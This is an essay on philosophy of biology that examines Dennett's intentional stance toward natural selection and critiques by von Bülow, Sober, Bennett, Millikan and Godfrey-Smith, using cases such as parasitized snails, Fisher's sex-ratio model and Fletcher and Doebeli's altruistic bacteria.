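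Such a computer could play chess against itself. An observer could predict every cell with certainty by applying the rules, but would have to work through trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised it was playing chess could work out the most likely move in their head. They would occasionally be wrong, because the chess program might be weak or stray cells might drift in and wreck the machine, but they would do far less work.

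Dennett thought that selection produces regularities of this kind without anyone having to write them down as rules. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though those principles aren't stated anywhere in the bird. The same reasoning can support treating selection as a chooser. The sentence "Mother Nature chose four eggs because the parents couldn't feed five chicks" summarizes the histories of a great many nests.

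But the sentence "birds that laid five eggs raised fewer chicks than birds that laid four" is just as short and covers the same nests. Dennett's definition shows that some general description of evolution captures a real pattern, but it doesn't yet favour one with a chooser in it. Von Bülow accepts that evolution contains real patterns we would miss if we looked only at the physics, but he thinks the intentional stance assumes more than we need to see them. To answer him, Dennett would have to show that thinking of selection as a chooser lets us win bets we would otherwise lose or find too difficult to work out. He would have had no reason to object to this standard, since he used it against astrology when he noted that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see in events.

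### Snails that may never find a defence

Dennett's reply to Ringen made it harder to say which bets would win. Ringen had used the case of the snails with the castrating parasite, and Dennett gave his guarded forecast for them in answer. According to Ringen, principles of optimality, which assume that selection arrives at the best available design, predict that the best response to the parasite will evolve. Dennett replied that there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight," and that the principles predict only that such a response will emerge or that it won't.

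Dennett was right about selection, but a forecast that something will or won't happen rules nothing out. The intentional stance does much better with a chess computer, where it rules out most of the legal moves. It also does better with people. We expect a thirsty person with a glass of water in front of them to drink it, and we are usually right. Dennett could fairly say that we have no guarantee about people either, but he needed to show that the stance succeeds with selection often enough to be worth using, and the snails give no reason to think it does.

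He can still predict that a defence will probably spread if a snail is born with it, its offspring can inherit it, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But anyone who knows how selection works can make this prediction without imagining a chooser.

He can also reason backwards from a trait to its purpose and then check the answer elsewhere. For example, some snails live with flatworms that castrate them. Biologists who compared different populations found that castration may select for snails that mature at a smaller size, a pattern first recorded in the California horn snail, as *Mortality affects adaptive allocation to growth and reproduction* recounts. The likely rationale is that a snail that breeds early can leave some young before a parasite castrates it. If so, snails should mature at smaller sizes where these parasites are more common, and biologists can test this in places nobody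 has studied yet. Rationales worked out in hindsight can therefore predict what biologists will find, even when they can't predict what evolution will do next. Dennett was content with this because he thought people can rely only on hindsight.

Selection also acts on the snails' parasites, favouring any that get past the snails' defences, so it is unclear whose side the chooser is on. Von Bülow points out that a single agent who kept improving both predators and their prey would seem to be at odds with itself, and that the stance is more likely to work if we apply it to one population at a time. This changes little in Dennett's method, since he already asked about one species' eggs or wings at a time. But it makes "Mother Nature" a misleading name, because there would have to be a great many choosers with conflicting aims.

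### Why human minds depend on it

One reason Dennett kept treating natural selection as a chooser was his view of meaning, which had little to do with predicting evolution. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have meaning in their own right, while a machine's states mean something only because people use the machine for a purpose. Dennett thought that the meaning of human thoughts is also derived, and that it comes from natural selection.

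He argued for this in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) with the story of a vending machine, which Bennett retells. The machine accepts both US quarters and a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa. In the United States, it makes a mistake whenever it accepts a quarter-balboa. Then it goes to Panama and works there for years. Now it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter. According to Dennett, this is because the owners want something different from the machine, not because one coin has become more common than the other.

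Animals raise a similar question. Suppose an animal catches flies but sometimes swallows a piece of windblown bark. We could say it thinks the bark is a fly, or we could say it only ever thinks it is catching something small and dark, in which case it is never wrong. Bennett and Dennett agree that we can't make sense of beliefs unless some of them can be false, so we need grounds for choosing the first description. Dennett would ask why the behaviour evolved. If selection favoured it because it caught flies, swallowing bark is a mistake.

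On this view, Mother Nature's purposes determine what the states of animals, including people, mean, just as the owners' wishes determine what the vending machine's states mean. Dennett couldn't treat the chooser as a mere figure of speech, because if selection had no purposes in any sense, our thoughts would have nothing to derive their meaning from.

The philosopher Jeffrey Foss took up this point in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance* (1994). He described people as "Unmeant Meaners", who can mean things although nothing meant anything by them. Foss accepted that our capacity for language and thought evolved, but he objected to the idea that evolution bestowed meaning on us. He also defended philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett had criticised for treating the meaning of thoughts as intrinsic.

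Someone might understandably resist the further idea. Evolution can't see anything, yet it produced animals that can. In the same way, it could have produced animals that mean things without having any purposes of its own to pass on. Dennett's own remark that Mother Nature is nobody even seems to support this objection.

Dennett could reply that if the behaviour spread because it brought in flies, this is enough to make swallowing bark a mistake, and nobody has to have intended anything. But then the selected-effect function explains the mistake without a chooser. Dennett would have to fall back on his claim that we can't establish what a behaviour was selected for without asking what Mother Nature had in mind.

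### Bennett's test for genuine goals

Bennett counted himself in Dennett's camp, and he agreed that evolution is similar enough to an individual with aims that it makes sense to talk of Mother Nature's plans. But he denied that we need to appeal to those plans to find out what an animal thinks. People explained one another's actions by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. They may have assumed that people and animals are well made, but they didn't need a theory of how that came about.

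Bennett would interpret the animal that swallows bark by looking at what else it does. If it catches flies in other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it is after flies and was wrong about the bark. If it never meets flies or bark in any other way, we may be unable to decide, but this matters little as long as we can identify mistakes elsewhere in its life.

The vending machine has no other behaviour to look at, so Bennett thought we can learn nothing about animals from it, even if only the owners' wishes can settle which coins are mistakes. He also noted that the comparison doesn't quite fit, because the owners' wishes concern what the machine is now for, and can change, while facts about evolution concern where an animal's behaviour came from.

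Dennett answered that he had deliberately chosen a machine so simple that nobody would suspect a hidden fact about which coins it "really" took for quarters. He then challenged his opponents to name a feature of more complicated creatures that brings in a new principle, and he didn't think Bennett had found one.

Bennett proposed what he called the unity condition. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does in terms of the chemical and the movement, so we have no reason to mention a desire for food. Another animal might respond to many different smells and sounds, and run, swim or climb depending on the situation, with nothing in common between these episodes except that each tends to bring it food. Bennett held that we may say an animal wants food only in a case like this second one. A thermostat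 fails the test, though Dennett was happy to take the intentional stance towards one. Bennett therefore advised him to drop the word "stance", because it suggests that we are free to see goals wherever we like.

Dennett accepted most of this but denied that it draws a line. One theorist may see a goal that unifies an animal's behaviour where another sees a convenient label for a long list of automatic responses. He pointed out that Bennett also asked what entitles us to expect new items on the list. Suppose the animal has run and climbed for food, and now has to dig for it. Bennett thought we can expect it to dig because it evolved to get food, or because it can learn how. Dennett agreed, and said he couldn't see how this differed from his own view. But Bennett used evolution to explain why we can rely on a pattern we have already found in the animal's behaviour, and thought learning could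 explain this equally well, while Dennett used evolution to decide what the animal believes in the first place.

Natural selection does better on Bennett's test than a thermostat does. Mammals cope with cold by growing thick fur, storing fat or hibernating, and these have little in common except that they help them survive the winter. But in Bennett's example, such unity lets us predict "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Given what Dennett conceded about the snails, we can't predict that selection will somehow find them a defence.

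Millikan suggests an explanation for this difference. She asks why a few sensible-looking actions should lead us to expect more. Suppose we can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the marks on it match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of the city only if we thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, Millikan argues, we can expect an animal to keep acting sensibly because natural selection designed it to do so. But nothing designed natural selection to pursue goals. We expect it to favour useful variants because we know that offspring inherit them and that their bearers leave more young, and we can know this without supposing that selection wants anything.

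## Explaining selection without beliefs or desires

Dennett thought that biologists can't establish what a trait was selected for without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober explained "selection for" in terms of causes alone, using the example of a mindless toy that sorts balls.

### Green balls and small balls

*From Toys to Games* describes the toy as having four levels, with the widest holes in the top level and the narrowest in the bottom one. The balls inside have different sizes and colours. When someone shakes the toy, each ball falls until it meets holes too narrow for it, so only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Suppose that all the smallest balls are green and no others are.

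Only green balls reached the bottom, so there was selection of green balls. There was also selection of small balls, since these are the same balls. But there was selection for smallness and not for greenness, because the balls got through due to their size. A small red ball would have reached the bottom too, and a large green one would have stayed higher up.

Sober applies the same distinction to organisms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had attacked the idea of "selection for". There is selection of a trait whenever individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, but there is selection for it only if the trait itself helps them survive and reproduce.

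Dennett knew of Sober's distinction and thought it helped his own case. In a 1990 passage that Millikan quotes, he cited it as evidence of natural selection's "discriminating" prowess. The distinction might suggest a mind because statements about what was selected for resemble statements about what people want, which can go from true to false when we swap one description of a thing for another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but he didn't want to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. Similarly, hearts that pump also thump, but only the pumping was selected for.

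Sober replies that the same is true of statements about causes. If everyone at a party drinks whisky with ice, the whisky drinkers and the ice drinkers are the same people, but only the whisky makes them tipsy. We can say this without supposing that their bodies have thoughts about whisky.

The whisky example comes from Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, and Sober (2010) uses it against them in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*. We can find out which ingredient is responsible by serving the whisky without the ice and then the ice without the whisky. Biologists could similarly ask how well an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently, or if it thumped without pumping. When two genes always occur together in a population, researchers can disable each in turn and then both to see which affects survival and reproduction. The process they are investigating needn't have a mind,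 even though the researchers do.

*Does teleology hang on in Venice*, on the blog Evolving Thoughts, objects that even the word "for" projects an investigator's ideas onto the world, because natural selection has no purposes. The objection would be fair if "selection for smallness" meant that smallness was the purpose of the sorting. But Sober means only that smallness made the difference, which would be true of the toy even if nobody had ever looked inside.

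### Ringen's choice for Dennett

Jon Ringen, who thought biologists could do without intentional language, used this point against Dennett in 1993. According to Dennett's reply, Ringen asked him to choose between siding with the biologists who explain purpose away by a mechanical model of selection and accepting real purposes in nature, as Aristotle did. If a system really has a purpose, Ringen thought, we can use that purpose to predict how it will respond to new circumstances. Natural selection only filters, so it doesn't meet this standard.

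Ringen (1993) argued in *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* that selection processes form their own category, neither mechanistic nor purposive. He included reinforcement, in which rewards make an animal's behaviour more frequent. He was defending B. F. Skinner, who objected to explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Dennett had compared this objection to Gould and Lewontin's objection to adaptationism. He wanted to use the intentional stance in both psychology and evolutionary biology, whereas Ringen wanted to keep minds out of the explanation in both.

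Dennett sided with neither group, because he thought purpose was less illusory than the first group believes and less fundamental than Aristotle's followers believe. He also said that it is hard in practice to tell what has been selected for, and that biologists who face this difficulty are right to fall back on what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the "dramatic idiom", the language of reasons and choices.

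Separating causes is difficult, especially for events that happened millions of years ago. But a historian who can't tell whether frost or drought ruined a harvest doesn't need to attribute intentions to the weather. Dennett needed to show that the dramatic idiom helps biologists separate causes in a way that ordinary causal inquiry can't.

A study of water boatmen, a kind of aquatic insect, shows how much ordinary inquiry can reveal. Jeler describes this 2004 study by Candolin in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*. Male water boatmen have a wide, claw-like segment on their front legs. When males competed directly for females, those with large segments had about the same mating success as those with small ones. But males with large segments also tended to have large bodies, which were an advantage. Candolin separated the effects of the two traits statistically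 and found that large segments were a disadvantage, which the advantage of large bodies had hidden.

Candolin also tested which males the females preferred. Males court by shaking their bodies and front legs, and large segments were an advantage in courtship. Large-bodied males were more successful only because they tended to have large segments. So female choice selected for large segments, while fights between males selected against them. We could say that Mother Nature was in two minds about the segments, but only after we had found the opposing selection through statistics.

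Dennett also defended the dramatic idiom by arguing that descriptions of selection lose their generality without it. Sober's favourite counterexample is a sex-ratio model that the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose that a population mates at random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

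Every animal has one mother and one father, so if 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring between them, the average male has two and the average female has three. Parents who produce daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren. If females became the majority, parents who produce sons could expect more. This holds for any species that meets the model's conditions, however its bodies work. The model is therefore as general as Dennett could want, and it doesn't refer to beliefs or desires.

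### What would Mother Nature believe?

Von Bülow accepts Dennett's chooser for the sake of argument and asks what she would believe. He compares her to a farmer who breeds animals for some trait, except that the trait she wants is reproductive success. In one population she "believes" that good eyesight helps animals survive and that survival helps them reproduce, so she "wants" them to see well. In a population that lives in dark caves, she "believes" that resources are better used for something other than eyes, so she "wants" small eyes or none.

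Mother Nature's beliefs show only in which animals survive and reproduce, so she could have a false belief only if the wrong animals did better. This can happen by chance, as when lightning kills a few keen-eyed animals or short-sighted ones happen to find more food. But von Bülow thinks such accidents could hardly continue for many generations in a large population. If a seemingly useful variant kept losing, we would suspect that it had a hidden drawback, perhaps that it attracted lightning.

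We can always say that Mother Nature chose a trait because it helped, so we never have to say that she chose it because she wrongly thought it would. Facts about what helped replace her beliefs in the explanation, and this is what von Bülow means when he says that she simply does what she "desires" to do.

Von Bülow underestimates luck. A new mutation that gives its bearers a one per cent advantage has only about a two per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because it usually disappears while still rare. Such a loss can affect a species permanently. But we still don't need to attribute beliefs to Mother Nature, since bad luck explains the loss and we gain nothing by adding that she misjudged the mutation.

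Outdated adaptations pose a more serious difficulty. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach lies over the sea. On a beach with hotels, many crawl inland and die. We can predict this just as well from the beaches on which their ancestors hatched as from a false belief, attributed to Mother Nature, that light means water. If selection acted on that belief, it would go on favouring turtles that crawl towards light. Instead, it starts to work against them as soon as the hotels turn on their lights, provided that some hatchlings inherit a weaker attraction to light.

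### The selection stance

Von Bülow thinks we also assume too much if we drop the beliefs and take the design stance, treating selection as a machine whose function is to improve reproduction. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can work out the shape of the handle's end from the hole, because someone made the two parts to fit. We can't reason like this about the parts of natural selection, because nobody designed it and no earlier process of selection shaped it. Defining its function as whatever it regularly brings about would give a function to everything that has a regular effect.

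Von Bülow therefore proposes a "selection stance" between the physical stance and the design stance. To take it, we pick a group of things and a quality that varies in degree among them. We then assume that some process keeps favouring things with more of that quality, and more of whatever contributes to it, so that such things become more common in the long run. In evolution, the things are organisms or copies of genes, and the quality is success in reproducing.

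Von Bülow tests the stance on the bird that feigns a broken wing. He replaces Dennett's soliloquy with a chain of conditional statements. For example, if the predator takes the parent for easy prey, the parent can lure it away, and if the parent lures it away, the chicks are safer. Each statement is true on average whether or not anyone believes it. These statements make up the whole rationale. Together they explain why birds that performed the display better left more descendants, without assuming that anyone chose the display.

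The chain includes what the predator takes the bird for, and we can't see that from the selection stance. Von Bülow admits that we need the design stance, and sometimes the intentional stance, to work out what is good for what. But we take these stances towards the animals. We know that the trick should work on a fox and not on a cow because we know what each animal wants. So Dennett was right that biologists who study this display need the intentional stance, but they don't need to take it towards natural selection.

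Dennett thought that anyone who stopped treating natural selection as a chooser would struggle to keep the claim that organisms have features for reasons nobody represented. Von Bülow suspects that Dennett wanted someone to "appreciate" these reasons for them to be real. Von Bülow thinks it is enough that someone could in principle recognise and use them. Dennett should have found this easy to accept, since he held that asteroids had centres of gravity before there were physicists.

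The selection stance also has weaknesses. Von Bülow calls his arguments "at best persuasive, not compelling", and he never managed to state the stance formally. He was unsure whether it is a stance in Dennett's sense or an abstract theory of selection processes. The stance applies to things as varied as antibodies in the immune system, animals that learn from reward and punishment, and the sieving of sand. This breadth suits a theory of sorting, and Sober's toy would be one of its simplest cases.

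A greater problem is von Bülow's assumption that selection makes progress in the long run. Dennett's snails may never evolve a defence against their parasite, and someone who takes the selection stance is no better placed to predict whether they will. Sober is more careful. On his causal account, saying that there is selection for a trait describes what the trait does for its bearers now and doesn't imply that better variants will turn up. Von Bülow could give up the assumption and lose little, since his explanation of the broken-wing display doesn't depend on it.

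### Goals without beliefs

Someone might accept that Mother Nature has no beliefs and still want to give her goals. The psychologist Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, describes a stance that would allow this. He compared thirteen ways in which philosophers and psychologists had divided up our thinking about purposes, and combined them into four stances. Two are close to Dennett's physical and design stances, and the other two come from splitting the intentional stance. In the "basic-goal stance", we expect an agent to pursue a fixed goal fairly efficiently, without supposing that it has beliefs that might be false. In the "belief stance", we also consider what it believes, including its mistakes.

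Varella argues that these last two are separate abilities, drawing much of his evidence from children. Infants begin to understand other people's goals in their first two years, but children usually don't pass false-belief tests until around age four. Some experiments suggest that children grasp false beliefs much earlier, at 15 to 18 months, so the gap may be smaller than the standard tests indicate. Autistic children can understand what someone sees and wants but tend to be late in understanding that someone is mistaken. Brain imaging also supports the distinction, since thinking about beliefs and thinking about goals engage partly different regions.

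This evidence concerns how people think, so it can't show whether natural selection has goals. But it makes von Bülow's proposal more plausible as psychology, because people evidently can attribute goals without attributing beliefs. It may also explain why it sounds natural to say that evolution "wants" something but much odder to say that it is "under the impression" that something is the case. Varella thinks biologists neither could nor should give up such language altogether. He argues that it helps them explain things briefly and think of new questions, although it also causes misunderstandings.

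The basic-goal stance would still mislead us if we applied it to natural selection. Even one-year-olds seem to expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means its surroundings allow, for example by going around a wall that is in the way. Natural selection often can't take such a detour, because every step has to be an improvement. Varella reserves the stance for agents that someone or something has designed to pursue goals, such as predators and prey, and natural selection isn't one of these. Von Bülow's stance fits selection better because it doesn't assume an agent or beliefs.

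### Could we drop people's beliefs too?

Dennett had a reply to all arguments of this kind. In 1993 he pointed out that we can always give up intentional language "in principle" and "settle for brute physical stance mechanism". This is as true of people as of evolution. If being able to explain selection without beliefs showed that Mother Nature has none, the same reasoning would show that we have none either.

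An example from *True Believers* supports this reply. Dennett imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker placed an order, without ever thinking of the broker as wanting to buy shares. The broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, with different movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Unlike us, the Martians would not see what all these ways have in common, so they would miss something real. Similarly, predators may have killed chicks in countless ways, and a purely physical history of each death would not reveal what the deaths had in common.

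This answers anyone who argues that we should drop Mother Nature simply because a physical explanation could leave her out. But neither Sober nor von Bülow proposes to replace her with physics. Fisher's model and von Bülow's statements about the broken wing are as general as Dennett's descriptions, and they too leave out the movements of particular molecules. Millikan also considers talk of Mother Nature's beliefs "otiose in biology", although she thinks biologists need to talk about functions.

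With people, we have no such replacement. Suppose two drivers leave the same office at the same time for the same street, and both want to get home quickly. The bridge on the shortest route is closed. One driver has heard this on the radio and the other hasn't. We expect the first to take the long way round and the second to drive to the bridge and turn back. Their goals and the roads are the same, so we can't predict this difference without knowing what each driver believes.

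The beliefs also lead to further predictions. The driver who hasn't heard about the bridge may phone home to say that dinner can go in the oven, or offer a colleague a lift across the river. In a passage Millikan quotes, Dennett said that belief-like states become worth attributing when they have "more to do", because they can serve as premises in many different pieces of reasoning. Millikan uses the tortoise as an example of a creature whose states have few such uses. It survives very well by growing a shell and pulling its head into it, and it can use the same few tricks in most situations without noticing much about them. Attributing beliefs becomes useful to an observer when an animal responds differently to the same immediate surroundings depending on what is happening further away.

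By this standard, natural selection does worse than the tortoise, and even worse than a thermostat. A thermostat with a lamp next to it will switch off the heating in a cold room, and we can explain this by saying that it "thinks" the room is warm. It has a state that is supposed to match the temperature but sometimes doesn't, and what it does next depends on that state. Natural selection has no such state, so its outcomes depend directly on the facts. Animals that are better at reproducing in their actual surroundings tend to leave more offspring, whatever their ancestors' surroundings were like.

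Dennett's comparison between people and selection therefore fails on the point his argument most needs. He was right that both can be described without beliefs, and that a physical description of either would miss a great deal. But talking about people's beliefs gives us predictions that no other practical method does, whereas we can replace talk of Mother Nature's beliefs with facts about what helps animals reproduce, which biologists have to find out anyway.

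He might still say that Mother Nature has desires. But people's desires help us predict what they do because those desires vary from person to person and change over time. According to von Bülow, Mother Nature has only one basic desire, which is the same in every population, and everything else she "wants" follows from that desire and the facts about how the animals live. Saying that she wants her creatures to reproduce means that the ones better at reproducing become more common.

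## Godfrey-Smith against agents in evolutionary theory

Someone who accepts that natural selection has no beliefs or goals may still want to describe evolution in terms of agents, with genes or organisms competing to leave more copies of themselves. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued against this picture in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). The book is mainly about the things that evolve, whereas Mother Nature is the process that shapes them. Samir Okasha later gave these two kinds of agent-talk separate names. But Godfrey-Smith's argument also affects Dennett. In the 2011 reviews of the book by Dennett and colleagues, Dennett wrote that the question "cui bono?", or "who benefits?", is central to all evolutionary thinking.

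### A habit that is hard to drop

Agential thinking means describing organisms, genes or selection itself as agents with goals and strategies. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's objections to it. Godfrey-Smith granted that it has "real heuristic power", meaning that it helps biologists think of explanations worth testing, but he called it "something of a trap". He thought it misleads people about how evolution works at the most basic level and is hard to stop, even for those who meant it only as a metaphor.

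Godfrey-Smith thought that agential thinking is powerful because it uses our abilities for dealing with other people. He drew on the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who found that people often fail an abstract logic puzzle but solve it easily when it is about catching someone who breaks a social rule. The biologist David Haig welcomed agential thinking for this reason, as a way to be smart about evolution. Godfrey-Smith was less pleased, because these abilities also make us feel that we understand something when we may not.

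Veit supports this with a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box with a door. The viewers attributed intentions and goals to the shapes. The experiment shows how easily we see agents where there are none, but the same tendency helps us notice real agents, so the result doesn't show that biologists reach false conclusions by thinking about agents.

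Godfrey-Smith took the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis's *Why Men Won't Ask for Directions* (2004). It means the tendency to explain every outcome of evolution by reasons, plots and strategies. Gould and Lewontin had complained about much the same habit thirty years before Godfrey-Smith. He added that the habit lasts because an agenda makes sense of things for us in a way that a list of causes doesn't.

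He thought that small hidden agents are especially seductive, and he grouped selfish genes with possessing demons and Freud's id and superego. David Queller, a biologist who also reviewed the book, doubted this, pointing out that gods have had a much stronger hold on people's minds than imps.

Dennett comes close to fitting Francis's definition. In a passage that Veit quotes, Dennett described the living world as "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons". He could answer that it isn't paranoid to see reasons everywhere if they are everywhere. The psychology of biologists doesn't show whether reasons are everywhere, so Godfrey-Smith also needed an argument about evolution itself.

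### An agent that has to last

An agent that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to exist for all that time, or it could neither reach the goal nor fail to. Organisms die too soon, so people who think of evolution as the pursuit of goals tend to look for something within them that lasts. Richard Dawkins chose the gene, which survives as accurate copies. He called things that survive in this way replicators and held that natural selection can't work without them.

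Godfrey-Smith disagreed, arguing that the requirement for something lasting comes from the agential picture and not from natural selection. In a species where every individual is unique and nothing passes unchanged from parent to offspring, tall parents may still tend to have tall offspring. If tall individuals also have more offspring, the species will become taller, even though nothing has lasted from the beginning of the process to the end. There has only been a succession of new individuals that somewhat resemble their parents.

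Dennett granted that such a species is easy to imagine, but objected that Godfrey-Smith hadn't explained how tall parents would have tall offspring without replicators hidden somewhere. The objection is reasonable for life on Earth, where inheritance depends mainly on genes. But Dawkins's claim was about natural selection in general, and Queller agreed with Godfrey-Smith that the claim was wrong. Queller added that he uses agential thinking all the time, so it evidently doesn't force anyone to make Dawkins's mistake.

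Queller also asked why Dawkins couldn't count organisms as loose replicators, since they make rough copies of themselves. Godfrey-Smith replied that this might work for a bacterium that splits in two, because each half continues the original, but a child of two different parents can't be a continuation of both. Sexual reproduction makes something new, so an agent that is supposed to last can't be an organism like us.

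Genes last longer, but Godfrey-Smith found it hard to say what counts as one. Dawkins and the biologist George Williams had defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as any stretch of DNA on which selection acts much faster than mutation and reshuffling break it up. Genes in this sense can overlap or lie inside one another, and a change in the environment can suddenly make some stretches qualify as genes and others stop qualifying. There is no single correct count of such genes in a human population, though we can count its chromosomes.

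Queller proposed treating each letter of DNA that varies in the population as a gene, which gives every gene a clear boundary. Godfrey-Smith replied that a population of single letters can then have only four kinds of members, so nothing new ever appears in it. Whether a letter spreads will also depend largely on the letters around it. These problems make a single letter a poor candidate for an agent with a strategy.

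Dennett had a different answer, because he thinks of a gene as information. A gene can outlast any particular strand of DNA, just as a poem can outlast every sheet of paper it was printed on. He imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A computer combines the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Dennett thinks that the baby is plainly Herb and Alice's child, although neither of them contributed any molecules, and that inheritance must therefore consist of passing on information.

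Godfrey-Smith accepted the example of the baby but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. He argued that we could also scan the parents' faces and have a computer design a robot with a blend of the two faces, and this wouldn't show that faces are made of information. In his view, what matters in inheritance is that a similar structure reappears, by whatever route.

Dennett's view gives the agentialist something that lasts, but a thing can last without benefiting from it. A poem gains nothing from a new edition, and the agentialist needs a further argument to show that a gene gains anything from a new carrier.

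### Dennett asks for bad examples

Dennett and Queller both defended agential thinking partly by defending the study of adaptation. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never attacked selection, adaptation or the use of optimality in biology. He accepted that biologists can call a trait an adaptation, say that four eggs are better than five, or ask what would happen to a particular mutation if it appeared in a particular population. He opposed only the idea that evolution is a contest between agents that persist while organisms come and go. He still disagreed with Dennett, because he rejected the view that "who benefits?" is the central question.

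Dennett's main complaint was that the book gave no examples of agential thinking sending biologists in the wrong direction or hiding a simpler truth. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples". He called the term "Darwinian paranoia" a brilliant piece of propaganda. Some biologists study the arms race between transposons, which are pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, and the genetic elements that combat them. Dennett thought that a biologist who finds strategic language useful for this work would be astonished to hear that she suffers from paranoia.

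Dennett also accused Godfrey-Smith of a double standard. Godfrey-Smith had written that higher-level processes "suppressed" the evolution of cells, that one member of a group might "prevent" others from reproducing as a way of dealing with a "problem", and that reproductive interests must be aligned. He conceded the talk of problems and interests but regarded "suppress" and "prevent" as ordinary causal words. He seems to be right about those, since a dam can prevent a flood. Still, his concessions show that a critic of agential thinking also finds it convenient. This fits his own warning that such thinking is hard to stop and Dennett's view that it is useful and mostly harmless equally well.

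Queller offered a practical test, which is to work out whether selection will favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer. W. D. Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness gives the answer much faster than a full model of the population would. We multiply each effect by the chance that the relative shares the gene, which is one half for a full sibling and one quarter for a half-sibling. The gain is 0.5 and the loss 0.75, so selection won't favour the gene. Queller found it natural to think of this as a gene deciding what is best for its own spread. He also used sickle-cell anaemia to argue that strategic reasoning can work better for genes than for organisms.

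The example shows that Hamilton's shortcut is useful, but it is less clear that thinking in terms of agents is. The calculation uses two offspring counts and two probabilities, and someone who had never heard a gene called selfish could do it just as quickly. Queller could answer that thinking about agents tells biologists which numbers to look for, but that is a claim about how people come up with ideas, and Godfrey-Smith had already granted it.

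Godfrey-Smith admitted that no argument of principle can defeat a method that works. Judging the method by its results would require comparing what biologists achieved by thinking about agents with what they achieved in other ways, which he did not do in his book. But he thought that its supporters usually treat it as an insight into how evolution works, not just as a useful method. He therefore looked for a case in which thinking about agents changes what we expect.

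### Helpers that never help their own kind

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it helps others reproduce but reduces the helper's own reproduction. Godfrey-Smith accepted that such behaviour can survive if the benefits mostly reach individuals that tend to pass the behaviour on. Someone who thinks in terms of agents may turn this into the stronger claim that there must be an underlying selfish gene that benefits. On this view, the organism loses out, but the gene gains because the organism's relatives carry copies of it.

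Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, described a thought experiment in which this isn't so. Some bacteria release a useful enzyme that others can use. A bacterium does so if it has gene A at one place in its genome or gene B at another. Those with both genes die, so the only helpers are Ab, which has just A, and aB, which has just B. Bacteria with neither gene, labelled ab, don't help. An experimenter then pairs every Ab bacterium with an aB, and every ab with another ab.

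Suppose that a bacterium without any help has a fitness of 10, that helping costs 1, and that receiving help adds 3.

| Type | Partner | Cost of helping | Help received | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ab | aB | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| aB | Ab | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| ab | ab | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both kinds of helper do better than the bacteria that don't help. If helpers start as a sixth of the population and these numbers stay the same, they will outnumber the others after nine generations. Yet carriers of A never help each other, and neither do carriers of B.

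Helping would die out if the experimenter paired the bacteria at random. If half of them were helpers, each bacterium would have an even chance of getting a helpful partner, so helpers would score 10.5 on average and the others 11.5. With these numbers, helpers do better only if they are more likely than non-helpers to have a helpful partner by a margin of more than one third, which is the cost divided by the benefit. Fletcher and Doebeli use the term "assortment" for this tendency of helpers to receive help, and argue that altruism always depends on it. Relatedness is one way to produce assortment, since relatives often live close together and carry the same genes.

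Godfrey-Smith used the case to argue against the view that altruism needs a selfish beneficiary. Someone who held this view would look for a gene whose help comes back to its own copies, find none, and wrongly predict that the helpers will disappear.

One could reply that this is ordinary reciprocity, since each helper gives up 1 and gets 3. Dawkins and others have long explained such exchanges in terms of agents, but Godfrey-Smith answered that we don't need an underlying agent to understand reciprocity. Calling A and B selfish beneficiaries only repeats that both become more common, and calling them partners adds nothing true to the statement that they meet and each does something useful for the other.

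The bacteria also don't reciprocate in the usual sense, because none of them adjusts its behaviour to what its partner does. In a second version of the thought experiment, a bacterium that helps can't benefit in return, because it releases the enzyme by bursting, and this kills it. Each carrier of A or B has a chance q of bursting. A carrier benefits only if it survives and its partner bursts, so its expected gain is (1 − q) × q times the benefit. If q is one half, this is a quarter of the benefit, and the helping genes will spread if that is more than non-helpers get. An agentialist could say that the genes A and B repay each other through their surviving carriers, but Godfrey-Smith could again say that this only redescribes the fact that both spread.

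His answer shows that we can do without the agents, but Dennett had asked for cases in which they mislead people. Anyone who asks whether A does well in these pairs will find that it does and correctly predict that it spreads. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, argues that Fletcher and Doebeli rely on a new concept of altruism that includes reciprocity. A biologist who keeps the older concept can say that the helpers aren't altruists and that the example is no exception to the rule that altruism needs a selfish gene.

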